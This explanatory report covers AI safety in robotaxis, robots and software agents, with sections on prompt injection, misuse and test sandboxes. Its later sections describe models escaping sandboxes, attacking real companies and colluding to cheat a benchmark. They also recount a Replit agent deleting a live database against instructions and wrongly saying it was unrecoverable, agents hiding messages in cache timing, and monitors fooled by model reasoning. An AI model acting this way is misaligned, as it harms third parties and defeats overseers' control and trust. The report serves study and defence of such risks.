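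A robot also can't safely learn from all its errors by making them, since nobody can reset a broken wrist.

Machines are harder to multiply than software. A program can be copied a thousand times in an afternoon, but each additional robot has to be built, delivered and powered. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Those cars can do damage only on the streets they can reach. Physical harm from AI is therefore easier to limit than harm through software, at least as long as there are few machines and people know where they are.

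Shared software weakens that bound. If a company sends one model update to its whole fleet, the same new fault can appear in every car at about the same time. Human drivers make mistakes too, but they don't all start making the same new one at once. If the fault causes one crash per million miles, a single car driving 150 miles a day would crash because of it about once every 18 years on average, but a fleet of 3,000 would have such a crash roughly every two days.

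### How a robotaxi came to drag a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, with a human-driven Nissan in the next lane. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her.

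| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the robotaxi's lane. The car continues to accelerate and reaches about 13.5 mph by the time she leaves the lane. |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one. |
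| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The software drops its track of her. From then on it identifies her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the car. |
| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. The software classifies the impact as a side collision. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
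| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car begins to slow. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The woman survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver, who had caused the first collision, fled.

This is an incompetence-based hazard, since the car failed at something everyone wanted it to do. The investigators found no failed hardware or software. The brakes, motor and steering carried out their commands correctly, but those commands were based on a wrong account of the situation. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of the car's sensors throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them after the collision.

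The robotaxi had much less time to decide to brake than to decide to pull over, although the two decisions look similar in the table. It was doing 18.4 mph when the woman entered its lane about 6.6 metres ahead. A car braking at 0.7 g, a hard stop on a dry road, needs about 4.9 metres to stop from that speed. This left 1.7 metres, or a fifth of a second, for the system to react. Koopman reports that immediate braking would have avoided the impact, but the command to brake came half a second later. No remote supervisor could have made that decision in time, so the car had to handle this itself, preferably by slowing down when the woman stopped in front of the Nissan.

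After the first stop, the car no longer needed to act as quickly. But it moved again after a twentieth of a second, before the remote staff in Arizona had connected to it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

The car moved because of a safety feature. Cruise had programmed its cars to reach a *minimal risk condition* after a collision, which in a case like this meant pulling out of traffic. Stopping in a live lane is also dangerous, so the rule is reasonable after a scraped door, but it was terrible with a person under the car. The car pulled over because its software had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car also misjudged its location and failed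 to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Koopman notes that the industry standard defines a minimal risk condition only as a stable stopped state, which need not carry the least risk.

Cruise then made things worse by failing to tell regulators about the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, according to Cruise's own statement. On 7 November the company recalled its software because the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should stay still. The defect affected 950 vehicles, according to the US road safety regulator NHTSA. Because the cars ran the same software, they all shared the fault that one woman's injuries had revealed, but a single correction could fix them all. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

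### Waymo's crash record

The Cruise crash shows how a driverless car can fail, but one crash isn't enough to compare how often driverless cars and people fail. That comparison requires the number of crashes, the number of miles driven, and a group of human drivers who faced similar conditions.

Waymo has the best data. The latest peer-reviewed crash rates appear to be in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. In July 2026, Waymo announced in *Not All Miles are Equal* that the journal Traffic Injury Prevention had accepted two of its studies, on how time and location affect crash risk. Waymo publishes newer figures on its safety website. The most useful outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US insurers fund.

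| Source | Driverless miles | Human comparison group | Difference in Waymo's crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million, through September 2025 | Drivers in four counties in 2023, adjusted for place and time | −82% any injury, −90% serious or fatal injury |
| Waymo's website | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | Drivers in Waymo's operating areas, adjusted for place | −82% any injury, −95% serious or fatal injury |
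| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Drivers in the same urban areas and years | −68% police-reportable crashes |

Robotaxis do much of their driving in dense districts and late at night, conditions in which people crash more, so the comparison with human drivers is adjusted for place and time. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would crash at 1.41 to 1.71 times the average rate, depending on the kind of crash. Without the adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to between 69% and 75%. That would still be a large reduction, so the main result does not depend on the adjustment being exactly right.

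Companies must report minor incidents that people would ignore, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. So Teoh and colleagues read the crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes that did, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. The judgement is subjective, but the researchers don't work for Waymo, and they also found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to the company's own figure.

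Waymo's crash reductions vary widely by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates below the human rate by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. That is plausible, because Waymo's own data show a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, and classifying injuries takes less judgement than classifying minor damage.

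Serious crashes are still rare enough that a handful would change the percentages. Waymo's 95% reduction reflects about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 predicted by the human benchmark. There is less evidence on deaths alone. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers might be expected to have about three over Waymo's entire distance. Showing a difference in deaths with any confidence would take many more miles.

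The number of crashes can grow even as the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo's cars tripled in Los Angeles County in 2025 as the fleet expanded, although the company's crash rate per mile has fallen every year since 2023. About 80% of the county's reported crashes in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury. The rate is the better guide for deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but the total may matter more to a hospital or fire service.

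These statistics leave out some harms. Before the dragging, San Francisco officials had complained that Cruise's cars obstructed emergency responders and blocked roads, which can lead to deaths without a collision. The record also covers a series of software versions, so it is evidence about the next version only if the company's testing catches new faults before release.

The most important limitation of these results is that they are about Waymo. Other companies do not publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation and track tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human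 driver. The tests were designed to probe the system's weaknesses and do not represent ordinary traffic, but a gap that large makes it hard to generalize about the safety of "driverless cars".

### Robots that take instructions

Robotaxi developers can build up evidence on a single task over millions of miles of driving. Developers of robots with vision-language-action models rely more on benchmarks, because their robots are supposed to do whatever someone asks.

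*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 1,312 tasks in simulated environments. Some agents operated websites or Android phones. Others planned household work by choosing from a list of skills such as opening, pouring and wiping, and others controlled a robot arm with seven-number commands. The researchers started with ordinary tasks and used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to add risks such as data loss, property damage or physical injury. Nobody in the tasks had bad intentions. The researchers then used fixed rules and GPT-5 to judge whether each agent had finished the task and whether it had done anything unsafe.

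The table shows selected results as percentages of tasks.

| Agent and setting | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Failed safely | Failed unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, websites | 9.64 | 14.94 | 15.42 | 60.00 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview, phone | 19.17 | 7.50 | 60.00 | 13.33 |
| GPT-5, household planning | 24.84 | 40.99 | 5.59 | 28.57 |
| RoboBrain2.0, household planning | 19.88 | 35.40 | 16.15 | 28.58 |
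| OpenVLA-OFT, robot arm | 35.19 | 21.67 | 17.78 | 25.37 |
| π0.5, robot arm | 13.89 | 10.00 | 38.33 | 37.78 |

The best agent, OpenVLA-OFT, completed just over a third of its tasks safely. GPT-5 finished about two thirds of its household tasks, more than any other planner, but did something unsafe in most of those it finished. A developer who measured only completion would have ranked it first and missed the unsafe behavior. Among the phone agents, GPT-4-1106-Preview looks safe largely because it accomplished so little, and Li and colleagues call the safety scores on phones artificially inflated.

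Li and colleagues checked some safety conditions during a task and others at its end. The most worrying result for robots is that Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, met 74% of the conditions at the end but only 9% of those that applied along the way. A good final state may be most of what matters on a website, but a robot can endanger someone before reaching one, for example by carrying a pan of hot oil over a child's head on the way to the stove.

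The researchers built a risk into every task, so these percentages aren't accident rates. The models are also well behind those of late 2026, and π0.5 lacked the extra training on similar tasks that the other two arm models received. One printed figure is evidently wrong, because the four outcomes for OpenVLA, another arm model, add up to 130%. The benchmark is better evidence that skill doesn't guarantee safety than of how safe any current robot is.

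Language models can also approve instructions that a robot should never carry out. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts about tasks that a robot might do around people. Some outputs discriminated directly, for example by labelling "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. Models also accepted dangerous or unlawful instructions, including taking away people's mobility aids. The study evaluated the models' answers without having robots act on them, so a further safeguard might have stopped some of these actions. However, a robot would use much the same movements to take away a crutch as to take away a broom, and the harm depends on whether someone needs the crutch to walk.

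Deliberate misuse is possible as well: researchers have bypassed the safeguards of robots that language models control and made them carry out harmful instructions.

### Force limits, interlocks and emergency stops

Safety engineers have long worked with machines they couldn't fully trust. They usually put a simpler system between the machine and the people around it, one that works whatever the main controller does. A force limit caps how hard a robot arm can press, an interlock stops movement when someone opens a gate, and an emergency stop lets anyone nearby halt the machine.

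ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, including its tools, fences and workpieces. The 2025 edition added guidance from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, on robots that share space with people. That specification sets force limits that vary by body part, such as 140 newtons for a trapped hand and 65 for a face. The arm in the earlier example, which pressed with 100 newtons, would be within the limit for a hand but well over the limit for a face.

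Another method is to stop the robot before contact. In simplified form, the minimum distance between a person and the robot is

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + d_s$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ the time the safety system takes to react, $t_s$ the time the robot takes to stop, and $d_s$ the distance it travels while braking. Take a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second and an arm moving towards them at 1 metre per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm then stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres, $S$ is 0.89 metres, before any margin for sensor error. The robot has to start braking while the person is still almost a metre away.

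These methods are strong because the formula does not depend on the model. Even if a vision-language-action model output the worst possible command, a properly designed safety system would still stop the arm. This guarantee is much stronger than an instruction to be careful, and it applies to both accidents and misuse.

However, it covers only hazards that the system can measure. A force sensor can't tell bleach from water, so a robot could pour bleach into a kettle while staying within its limits on speed, force and distance from people. Engineers deal with such hazards by assessing each application. They find out what the robot will handle, where people will stand and what could go wrong, and then design the installation accordingly. This works for an arm that welds the same car door all day, but it is much harder for a robot sold to attempt any task its owner can describe, because nobody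 can list those tasks in advance.

A low force limit can also prevent a robot from doing its job, since turning a seized valve or lifting a patient out of bed takes considerable force. Emergency stops are difficult to design for machines that need power to stay upright. Engineers already distinguish between cutting power at once and braking under power before cutting it, but both may be unsafe for a two-legged robot carrying a load down a staircase.

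The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from January 2027, will require an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, such as a learned person detector that determines when a robot arm must stop. The requirement may not cover a general-purpose model that only chooses the arm's movements and has a conventional safety system around it. The manufacturer would still have to assess the machine's risks, but could often do so without an outside body.

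The regulation treats a software update or other digital change after sale as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Such a modification can trigger a new assessment. This rule is fairly easy to apply when an update raises a robot arm's top speed. It is harder to apply when an update replaces the AI model controlling the arm, because the motors, force limit and top speed could stay the same while nobody may know which new instructions the arm will carry out.

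## Programmatic tool use: acting through software

A language model that acts through software sends its requests to another program, whose main purpose is to carry them out. This differs from a robot arm, which a well-designed safety controller can stop whatever command the model sends. Acting through software also requires no special machinery, because most businesses already run plenty of software that accepts commands.

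### One tool call

A *tool* is a function that a model can request by name. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use *harness* to mean the program that turns a model's outputs into actions and the results of those actions into new inputs for the model. Suppose a shop's harness gives a model one tool for finding customer records and another for changing them, and an employee asks the model to correct the address of a customer named Okafor.

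1. The harness sends the model the employee's request and a description of each tool, including the arguments it takes.
2. The model generates a short piece of structured text, such as `{"tool": "find_customer", "surname": "Okafor"}`. Nothing has happened to the database yet.
3. The harness checks that the text has the right format and names a real tool. It may also compare the request with a list of permissions, or wait for a person to approve it.
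4. The harness runs the function, using a database login that the model never needs to see.
5. The function finds two customers named Okafor. The harness turns this result into text, adds it to everything the model has received so far, and runs the model again.
6. The model requests a change to one of the two records. The cycle repeats until the model outputs an ordinary reply to the employee.

If the model picks the wrong Okafor, every check in this sequence still passes. The harness can confirm that the customer number is a number, but not that it belongs to the Okafor who moved house.

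The employee's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of the database all reach the model as one sequence of text. This makes new tools easy to add, but it also means anyone who can write to the database may be able to influence what the model does next.

### Functions, code and screens

A programmer writes a fixed function such as `find_customer` in advance to do one job. The programmer knows roughly everything the function can do and can build in limits. A refund function might reject any amount over £50.

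A code-execution tool accepts a whole program. The model can write ten lines that loop through every customer, so one request may change 80,000 records. To know what the request will do, a reviewer has to read the program, and even that may not be enough if the program's behaviour depends on data it fetches while running. Developers therefore often run such programs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks.

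With screen control, the harness sends the model screenshots and the model returns mouse clicks and keystrokes. This works with almost any program that a person can use, including old ones that offer no other connection. It is slow because the model usually needs a new screenshot after every few actions. It is also the hardest kind of tool to restrict, because the harness receives a click as coordinates, and the same coordinates might mean "Cancel" in one window and "Delete all" in the next. Websites are difficult for agents in any case, as GPT-5's results in BeSafe-Bench showed.

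### The Model Context Protocol

A developer could connect an AI application to a calendar, a database and a payment service by writing a separate connector for each. Connecting ten applications to fifty services this way would take 500 connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a shared format for these connections. Each application and each service needs to support it only once, so the same ten applications and fifty services would need 60 implementations instead of 500 connectors. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) calls MCP the dominant open protocol for agent tools.

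An *MCP server* is a small program that offers tools for a particular service or environment. When an application connects, the server returns a list of its tools with descriptions, and the harness passes the list to the model. If the model requests a tool, the harness forwards the request to the server, which runs the tool and sends back the result.

MCP makes it very easy to give an AI system new ways to act. A user can give a coding agent control of a web browser with a single command, and the company that developed the agent may never know. The user has to trust the MCP server's author, who wrote the tool descriptions that the model reads and may change what a tool does in a later version.

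### What the tools are for

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected public MCP servers from GitHub, where programmers share code, and from Smithery, a directory of servers. Filtering reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each tool as perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) or action (changing something outside the agent). Fourteen human checkers agreed with 81% of the labels they reviewed.

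| Kind of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Working through biomedical questions | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools only read data, but developers mostly download tools that take actions. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

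Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer drove much of this growth. General-purpose tools, which aren't confined to one service and are the hardest to restrict, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Tools that can take actions made up 94% of general-purpose downloads.

Software development and other IT work account for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. Action tools mostly support medium-stakes occupations, such as systems administration, but finance is an exception. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, by contrast, Stein found tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions.

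AI systems also help to build the tools. Stein found traces of AI assistance in 28% of the servers, and the share among newly created servers rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. These figures are probably underestimates, because the method detects only clearly labelled traces, such as a coding agent's name in a project's history. An agent that can write tools can expand the set of actions available to it without waiting for a programmer. If agents start writing tools for a single job and discarding them afterwards, surveys of public servers will miss them.

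The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers, and they count installations, each of which might lead to thousands of requests or none. Installing the same server on ten new virtual machines (simulated computers) may count as ten downloads, while a company that connects to a server hosted elsewhere may not count at all. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

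The split between kinds of tool has another weakness, because each download of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has twenty tools for clicking and typing and two for reading pages, one download adds twenty uses to action and two to perception, even if the user only reads pages. The increase is so large that action tools very likely do account for a larger share of use than before, but the 65% doesn't measure the share of agents' requests that change something.

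Anthropic can directly examine requests to its own models. In February 2026 its researchers estimated that 73% of tool calls through its public interface had some human involvement and that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. They relied on Claude to make these judgements, often with little information about what happened after a request. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent platform that handled ten million actions a day would carry out 80,000 irreversible ones. The longest stretches that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked without stopping also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

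### Speed, copies and borrowed permissions

An employee deleting records by hand may notice at the tenth one that something is wrong, while a program that deletes them in a loop may finish all 80,000 in a few seconds. The language model's speed hardly matters, since it only has to write the loop once. The robot arm in the previous section had a top speed and a stopping distance, but software has no comparable limit unless somebody sets one, for example by making the database refuse more than a hundred deletions an hour.

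Criminals and companies can also copy an agent easily. Like robotaxis with the same software, the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If two thousand shops use one assistant and it misreads a supplier's new date format, they may all cancel deliveries on the same morning. Stein says that one bad update to a widely used model could cause correlated failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure, but acknowledges that such structural risks are still mostly theoretical.

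Software usually accepts or rejects a command based on which account sent it. An agent that works under an employee's login can therefore do anything the employee can, including things the employee would never do. Many companies give their staff wider permissions than they need, partly because narrower ones take time to administer and partly because they trust people to use good sense. Neither reason justifies giving the same permissions to an agent.

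Acting through software has the advantage of leaving records. A database can log every command, and a harness can save the whole transcript of a run, including the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. An investigator may be able to use these records to reconstruct an incident step by step, which is rarely possible when an AI system acts by persuading someone. But if the agent used an employee's login, the database log will attribute its actions to the employee. Logs can also help prevent harm only if a person or program reads them in time.

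### Mistakes, hijacking and misuse

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

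The agent had permission to delete the data, and the only obstacle was an instruction in its text input. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones. With that separation, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data. The case also shows the danger of relying on an agent's description of its own error, because Lemkin could easily have believed the description and given up. It is not the only such case. Stein notes that mistakes by agents in real use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

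Hijacking can turn an agent against its user even if the agent has no fault of this kind. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or the poisoned knowledge base in the earlier example. Developers train models to give priority to the user's instructions, but the model receives the user's text and the attacker's text through the same channel, and training doesn't reliably teach it to tell them apart. The attacker needs a way to get text to the agent, and the agent must have a tool that can serve the attacker's purpose. According to Stein, criminals have already used manipulated agents to transfer cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

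Prompt injection can also make ordinary security flaws more serious. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test in which US government experts found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web for its user. The experts first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack and got past those protections about half the time. An attacker who did this could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to.

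A hijacked agent may spread the hijacking to other agents that read its messages. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that personal agents connected by e-mail, Slack and shared documents have exactly what a worm needs. A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers without anyone's help.

In cases of misuse, the person giving the instructions is the attacker. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. It told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security firm and divided it into steps that each looked harmless.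 Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points.

The operation relied more on standard software tools connected through MCP than on new methods of attack. The agent's contribution was to do the work faster than a human team could. But Claude sometimes reported obtaining working passwords when it hadn't, so the attackers had to check its results. Security specialists criticised Anthropic for publishing few technical details, such as network addresses or code samples, that outside investigators could use to verify its account. The 80 to 90% figure is therefore the company's estimate from its own records.

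### Models under test that entered real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that two models built for cybersecurity work had been trying to cheat on a benchmark and had used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge. They reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

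The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, covers a review of 141,006 test runs. The company later found a fourth incident, which that review had missed. It dated from January, so the record had been available for months before anybody noticed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

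All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could search. But a misconfiguration in exercises built by Irregular, a testing company, gave them internet access. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because the exercises were meant to measure their abilities. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes how each model behaved.

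- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target with the same name as a real company. In four separate runs, it attacked the real one, downloaded user data and deleted records. Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise.
- **An internal research model** couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It had tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Later it identified the system as real and stopped.
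- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python.

The Mythos 5 run worried Anthropic most. The model had found a document showing that someone at the fictional company would install a package that did not yet exist, so it set out to publish a package under that name. It needed an e-mail address to register with PyPI, and it took hundreds of actions trying to get a phone number for the e-mail account, including attempts to find money to pay for the number. It then found a free e-mail service that worked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. All of them probably belonged to security companies that scan new packages.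 One scanner leaked a password, which Mythos 5 used to enter the live database of the company that ran the scanner.

Early in the run, the model reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet around it was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. On this view, the models attacked real companies because they had false information about where they were. By September the company had changed its mind after reading the models' reasoning more closely, rerunning edited transcripts and examining the models' internal activity. Two of its experiments with Mythos 5 are directly relevant to the July explanation.

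In one case, researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the model had identified only about 1% as real in its reasoning during the original run. The model could therefore recognise evidence that a system was real, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

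In the other, the researchers reran the model from a point shortly before it committed to the upload, after adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, much as before. This suggests that the false belief was not the whole explanation, since weakening it did not noticeably reduce the attacks. The model stopped using the original route only when a line stated outright that the server was live on the public internet.

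These experiments suggest that the July explanation was incomplete, but they don't establish what the model "really believed", and Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to grade the results. The misconfiguration was still necessary, since none of the attacks could have happened on a properly isolated network. In the hazard taxonomy's terms, the models were competent at breaking in but incompetent at judging where they were.

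The research model's decision to stop is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it first appeared. In July, Anthropic took it as a hopeful sign that newer models might respond better. But when researchers reran the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so the original outcome may have been luck. A simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise provides better evidence of progress. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before taking such an action, the newer models always stated that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true.

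Other companies have reported similar incidents in less detail. In August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security vulnerability at another company. According to Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described Meta's statement as very brief and vague, and the statement gave little basis for judging what the model had been trying to do. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular, and Willison reports that in one case it guessed passwords to get in. Without the instructions and transcripts from these tests, it is hard to tell whether the two models misjudged their surroundings as Anthropic's did.

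Because Irregular was involved at Anthropic, Meta and Google, these incidents are less independent than the number of companies suggests. They may reflect one supplier's test environments as much as AI models in general. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the OpenAI case, where the agent found its own way out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Better isolation would not have helped, because the test required a connection.

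### OpenAI's pause and its new containment

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models. It built what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web where models can learn to browse and use applications. Some outside connections remained for logging, performance measurements and logins, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

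In September a model got out anyway by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused frontier training on 20 September and resumed it on 1 October, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI had first paused training in August, when it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

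During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its own research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines. They also found that two agents could communicate by changing data in a processor's cache, a small fast memory, and timing how long it took to load. Almost every service that still had an outside connection contained a flaw that gave the agents limited internet access. OpenAI reported that none of the routes was easy for agents to exploit while hiding from its monitors.

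OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the new arrangement, in which sandboxes restrict a model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break through these defenses. Monitoring now covers all internal uses of frontier models with tools. It adds about 20% to the computing cost of that work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

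These measures suit training, where a model can learn a lot from stored web pages. They are much less useful after release, because customers pay for agents that book real flights and change real code. OpenAI accepts that it must rely more on alignment and system-level controls as models gain wider access.

### Narrow permissions, approval and undo

Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. The shop's agent could have an account that can read customer records and change addresses but can't delete anything. Like the force limit on a robot arm, this protection does not depend on the model. If the agent has its own account instead of an employee's, the logs also show which actions were the agent's.

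Limiting an agent's permissions requires somebody to know in advance what the task needs. This is easy when the task is correcting addresses, but difficult when it is fixing an unknown problem with a website. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops halfway and its user grants more, perhaps permanently. General-purpose tools make the problem worse. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, whereas a browser can download either a necessary file or malware. Blocking the browser would keep out the malware but also prevent the agent from downloading the file it needs.

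A harness can also require a person to approve certain requests. In one survey that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Approving 400 requests a day at 15 seconds each would take someone an hour and forty minutes, and that person would probably stop reading them long before the end. Anthropic's February study found that new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have switched from approving every step to watching for problems.

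It makes sense to save people's attention for consequential actions. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require human authentication for large financial transfers or legal registrations. A harness can easily enforce this when the agent pays by calling a payment function, but if the agent clicks a button on a web page, the harness first has to recognise that the click is a payment.

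Written instructions are a poor substitute for these controls, as Lemkin discovered. Anthropic measured this by adding a reminder to the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model received, it stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. Some of the runs in these incidents lasted more than a day, so a great deal of text would have followed a rule given at the start of the task. A check in the harness applies equally to every action, however long the run.

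Automated monitors can read far more than people can, but they can still miss incidents. Anthropic tested several on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and a filter in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Monitors that judge an agent's actions are harder to mislead in this way than those that rely on its explanations.

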